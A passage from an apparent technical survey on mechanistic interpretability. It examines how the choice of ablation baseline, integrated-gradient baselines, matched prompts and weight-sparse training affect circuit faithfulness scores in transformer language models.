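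*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation when the researcher wants to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name, and mean ablation when the researcher only wants to know what determines which name it produces.

A comment on the forum version, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, adds that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless the researcher also specifies the dataset used to compute the mean. If only a tenth of ordinary web text calls for a name, and head 1 outputs zero elsewhere, its average over web text is 0.5. Mean ablation with that average lowers the score by 4.5, almost as much as zero ablation.

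### How much circuit scores change

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the average of some measure of the output, and "nothing" is the model with every part ablated. The replacement affects both the top and the bottom of this fraction. In the example, take head 2 alone as the circuit and consider only prompts that call for Mary. Under zero ablation, its faithfulness is (2 − 0)/(7 − 0), or 29 percent. Under mean ablation, it is (7 − 5)/(7 − 5), or 100 percent.

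Miller and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score is the logit difference recovered: the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. (This measure would ignore head 1 in the example under every replacement, because head 1 favours both names equally.)

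The original test used mean ablation and gave 87 percent. Miller and colleagues varied the details:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating individual connections instead of whole parts gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 percent in one version.
- Ablating parts at every position in the text, instead of leaving the circuit's parts intact at the positions where they matter, lowered the score.
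- Averaging over a larger set of prompts for mean ablation raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. The replacement value was therefore only one of several choices that strongly affected the scores. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

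A second experiment shows that the replacement can change which circuit is correct. It used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation therefore replaces it with an identical value, which makes the connection look unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys information that the program needs. Three automatic search methods, all using resample ablation, perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resample ablation but failed to recover the one defined by zero ablation.

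A different circuit doesn't always mean a different explanation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits had different connections, but they worked on one another's inputs. A shared core recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Comparing only the circuits' parts could therefore exaggerate the effect of changing the replacement.

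### Learning the replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that ablating part of a model can damage its performance. Ablation deletes the information that the part carried about the prompt, and researchers want to measure the effect of that loss. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, if the part's output is replaced with zero, that might be a value the part never produces, or one that signals something specific to the rest of the model.

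Their method, optimal ablation, reduces spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M_a(X), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the original model's prediction for a prompt X, M_a(X) is its prediction when the part always outputs a, and L measures the difference between them. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without looking at the prompt has a lower expected L than the best constant. The expected L of a random replacement is an average of the expected L of each constant it might take, so it can't be lower than the smallest of these.

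They tested six kinds of ablation on GPT-2 small with the same name-completion task. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods may therefore come from the replacement rather than from the loss of the part.

Optimal ablation also agreed most closely with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching prompt with different names. Its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This shows that optimal ablation can approximate the results of counterfactual ablation when no matching prompt is available, but not that either method gives the right answer.

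In the two-head example, minimising the squared error gives replacements of 5 for head 1 and 0 for head 2, which are their averages over the chosen prompts. Head 1 therefore also appears unimportant under optimal ablation. Researchers no longer have to choose the replacement values, but they still choose the dataset, and a different set of prompts could reverse this result.

It also requires a choice of loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, starts from the average and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps to improve the model's predictions of the correct text. Li and Janson instead try to preserve the model's original predictions, including its mistakes.

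With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation also had 62 percent less error than the best under mean ablation and 88 percent less than the best under resample ablation. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than researchers had thought. That is plausible, but choosing many constants to reduce the error also gives a circuit help that the original model didn't have.

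### When the replacement matters less

Other studies have changed the replacement and reached the same conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. They found the circuits with two attribution methods. EAP-IG applies IG along the line from a matched prompt to the original, and RelP replaces the gradient with a signal based on layer-wise relevance propagation. Li and Subramani ablated each circuit with zeros and then with averages.

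"Necessity" in the table is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of similar parts, divided by the original accuracy. The correlation is between the accuracy losses under the two replacements.

| Parts | Method | Correlation | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
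| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The choice of attribution method mattered far more. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

These results don't contradict those of Miller and colleagues, because the tests differ. Li and Subramani switched off the circuit and left most of the model running. Miller and colleagues left the circuit running and replaced almost everything else, so the replacement values had many more ways to affect the output. Li and Subramani also kept the circuits fixed as they varied the replacement, so their comparison doesn't show whether searching with a different replacement would have found the same circuits.

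*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that when only selected heads were kept, scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one model, keeping only a comparison set of heads often scored higher than keeping only the circuit, but removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. A high score can therefore come from switching off other heads that were interfering.

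Two narrower checks also found that results held when the replacement changed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Switching off a group of attention heads made the models return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the prompt. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) found that its circuits were still smaller than those of competing methods when it used zeros instead of averages as replacements. Large effects can evidently persist when the replacement changes, as large gaps between features do in an additive model.

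### Integrated Gradients between layers

Ablation removes a part completely, whereas IG adds up its effect along a path. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using IG to measure how strongly the features in one layer influence those in a later one. The formula is the same as for pixels, with internal activations in place of the input.

Apollo Research's main argument relies on the fact that researchers can describe a layer's vector of activations with any set of axes. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the activation is (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the first points along the activation, its coordinates become (5, 0). Apollo Research holds that the first coordinate should then receive all the credit, because the second is inactive. A straight path gives this result for every function, while a path that bends away from the line can give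 credit to the inactive coordinate. The proof sketch uses the same theorem by Friedman as Jia and colleagues, so it needs the same extra assumption about negative scores.

This argument supports using a straight path but doesn't determine where it should start. If the baseline is (3, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), only the second coordinate changes, so it gets all the credit. Apollo Research considers zero and the dataset average as baselines, and says it has no principled way to choose.

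Each option can also make baselines inconsistent between layers. Suppose a ReLU, which turns negative values into 0, receives an input of −1 on half of the data and 1 on the rest. The average input is 0, for which the ReLU outputs 0, but its average output is 0.5. When the input is 1, IG from the average input accounts for a change of 1 in the output, although the output is only 0.5 above its average. A zero baseline avoids this inconsistency for a ReLU but not for the logistic function, which turns 0 into 0.5.

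One commenter on the post rejects completeness as a requirement and argues that the slope at the baseline shouldn't matter. Apollo Research combines scores over a dataset by taking the square root of their average square. This stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but it also gives up completeness, because the results no longer add up to the change in output.

### Stating the contrast in advance

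A matched pair of prompts makes the comparison explicit before the search for a circuit begins. The prompts have the same form but different correct answers, and the second supplies the replacement values. A user can therefore learn why the model chose Mary rather than John.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) builds this contrast into training. The method ranks a model's connections and cuts the weakest by replacing the activations they carry with those from the matched prompt. It then trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's predictions. It keeps a cut only if accuracy on the task falls by at most five percentage points and general language modelling worsens by at most 5 percent.

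Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were in 30 of 32 cases smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The main comparisons all use matched prompts as the replacement, and the add-on learns to work with those values. The small circuits are good evidence that training can concentrate a behaviour, but they don't show robustness to other replacements.

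Matched prompts also hide whatever the two prompts share. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an example in which a model has to track whether a variable in computer code is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so replacing activations within the pair leaves the name intact, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments at OpenAI, they found that matched prompts made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfying circuits. Li and Janson add that some tasks may have no suitable pairs, and that constructing pairs takes human judgement.

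### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues instead train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. If the weight between two parts is zero, the first has no direct effect on the second, whatever value replaces its output. This leaves fewer connections through which the choice of replacement can matter.

The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The circuit for each task was the smallest set of parts a search could find that kept the error below a target, with every other part fixed at its average over the training data. At the same error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of comparable ability. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance, which suggests that the model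 needed it. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

Sparse training doesn't define what it means for a part to be absent, because researchers replace absent parts with an average only when they look for the circuit. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Any unused connections that lead into the circuit still deliver a replacement value.

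Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than replacing each unused part with any value it takes in training. In early results, the stricter test was much harder for their circuits to pass. They defend using the mean by arguing that unnatural values should usually harm performance, which would make circuits look larger than they are.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication that casts doubt on this defence. The replication compared zero ablation with mean ablation in small models trained on simple stories. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits, so the author used it for the remaining experiments. A commenter reports generally finding the opposite, so the result may depend on the model or the task.

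The small circuits often failed to reflect the original model:

- A circuit of about 30 parts was over 95 percent accurate on a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a girl had to continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten parts.
- Some parts responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.
- On a task with two names, the search often found a circuit that picked the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. This worked on the examples used in the search, where the genders always differed, but failed when they were the same. The full model was still right 81 percent of the time in that case.

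These failures show that unnatural values, at least zeros, can help a circuit as well as harm it. In hindsight, the author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have had around 100 parts. Choosing the replacement that gives the smallest circuit has the same weakness as choosing a baseline by its deletion score.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains single weights by the effect of ablating them. Removing weights doesn't avoid the baseline problem, even though zero is the natural value for a missing connection, because setting a weight to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the signal that passes through it. In the two-head example, cutting head 1's connection to the output lowers the score by 5, although mean-ablating the head doesn't change the score.

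Another commenter on the replication proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unused parts to ablate. An unfaithful circuit may work only because the effects of removing all the unused parts cancel out, and the adversary can break that balance by restoring some of them. The proposal still replaces the ablated parts with zeros or averages. An adversary that could also choose between those values would test robustness to the baseline more directly.
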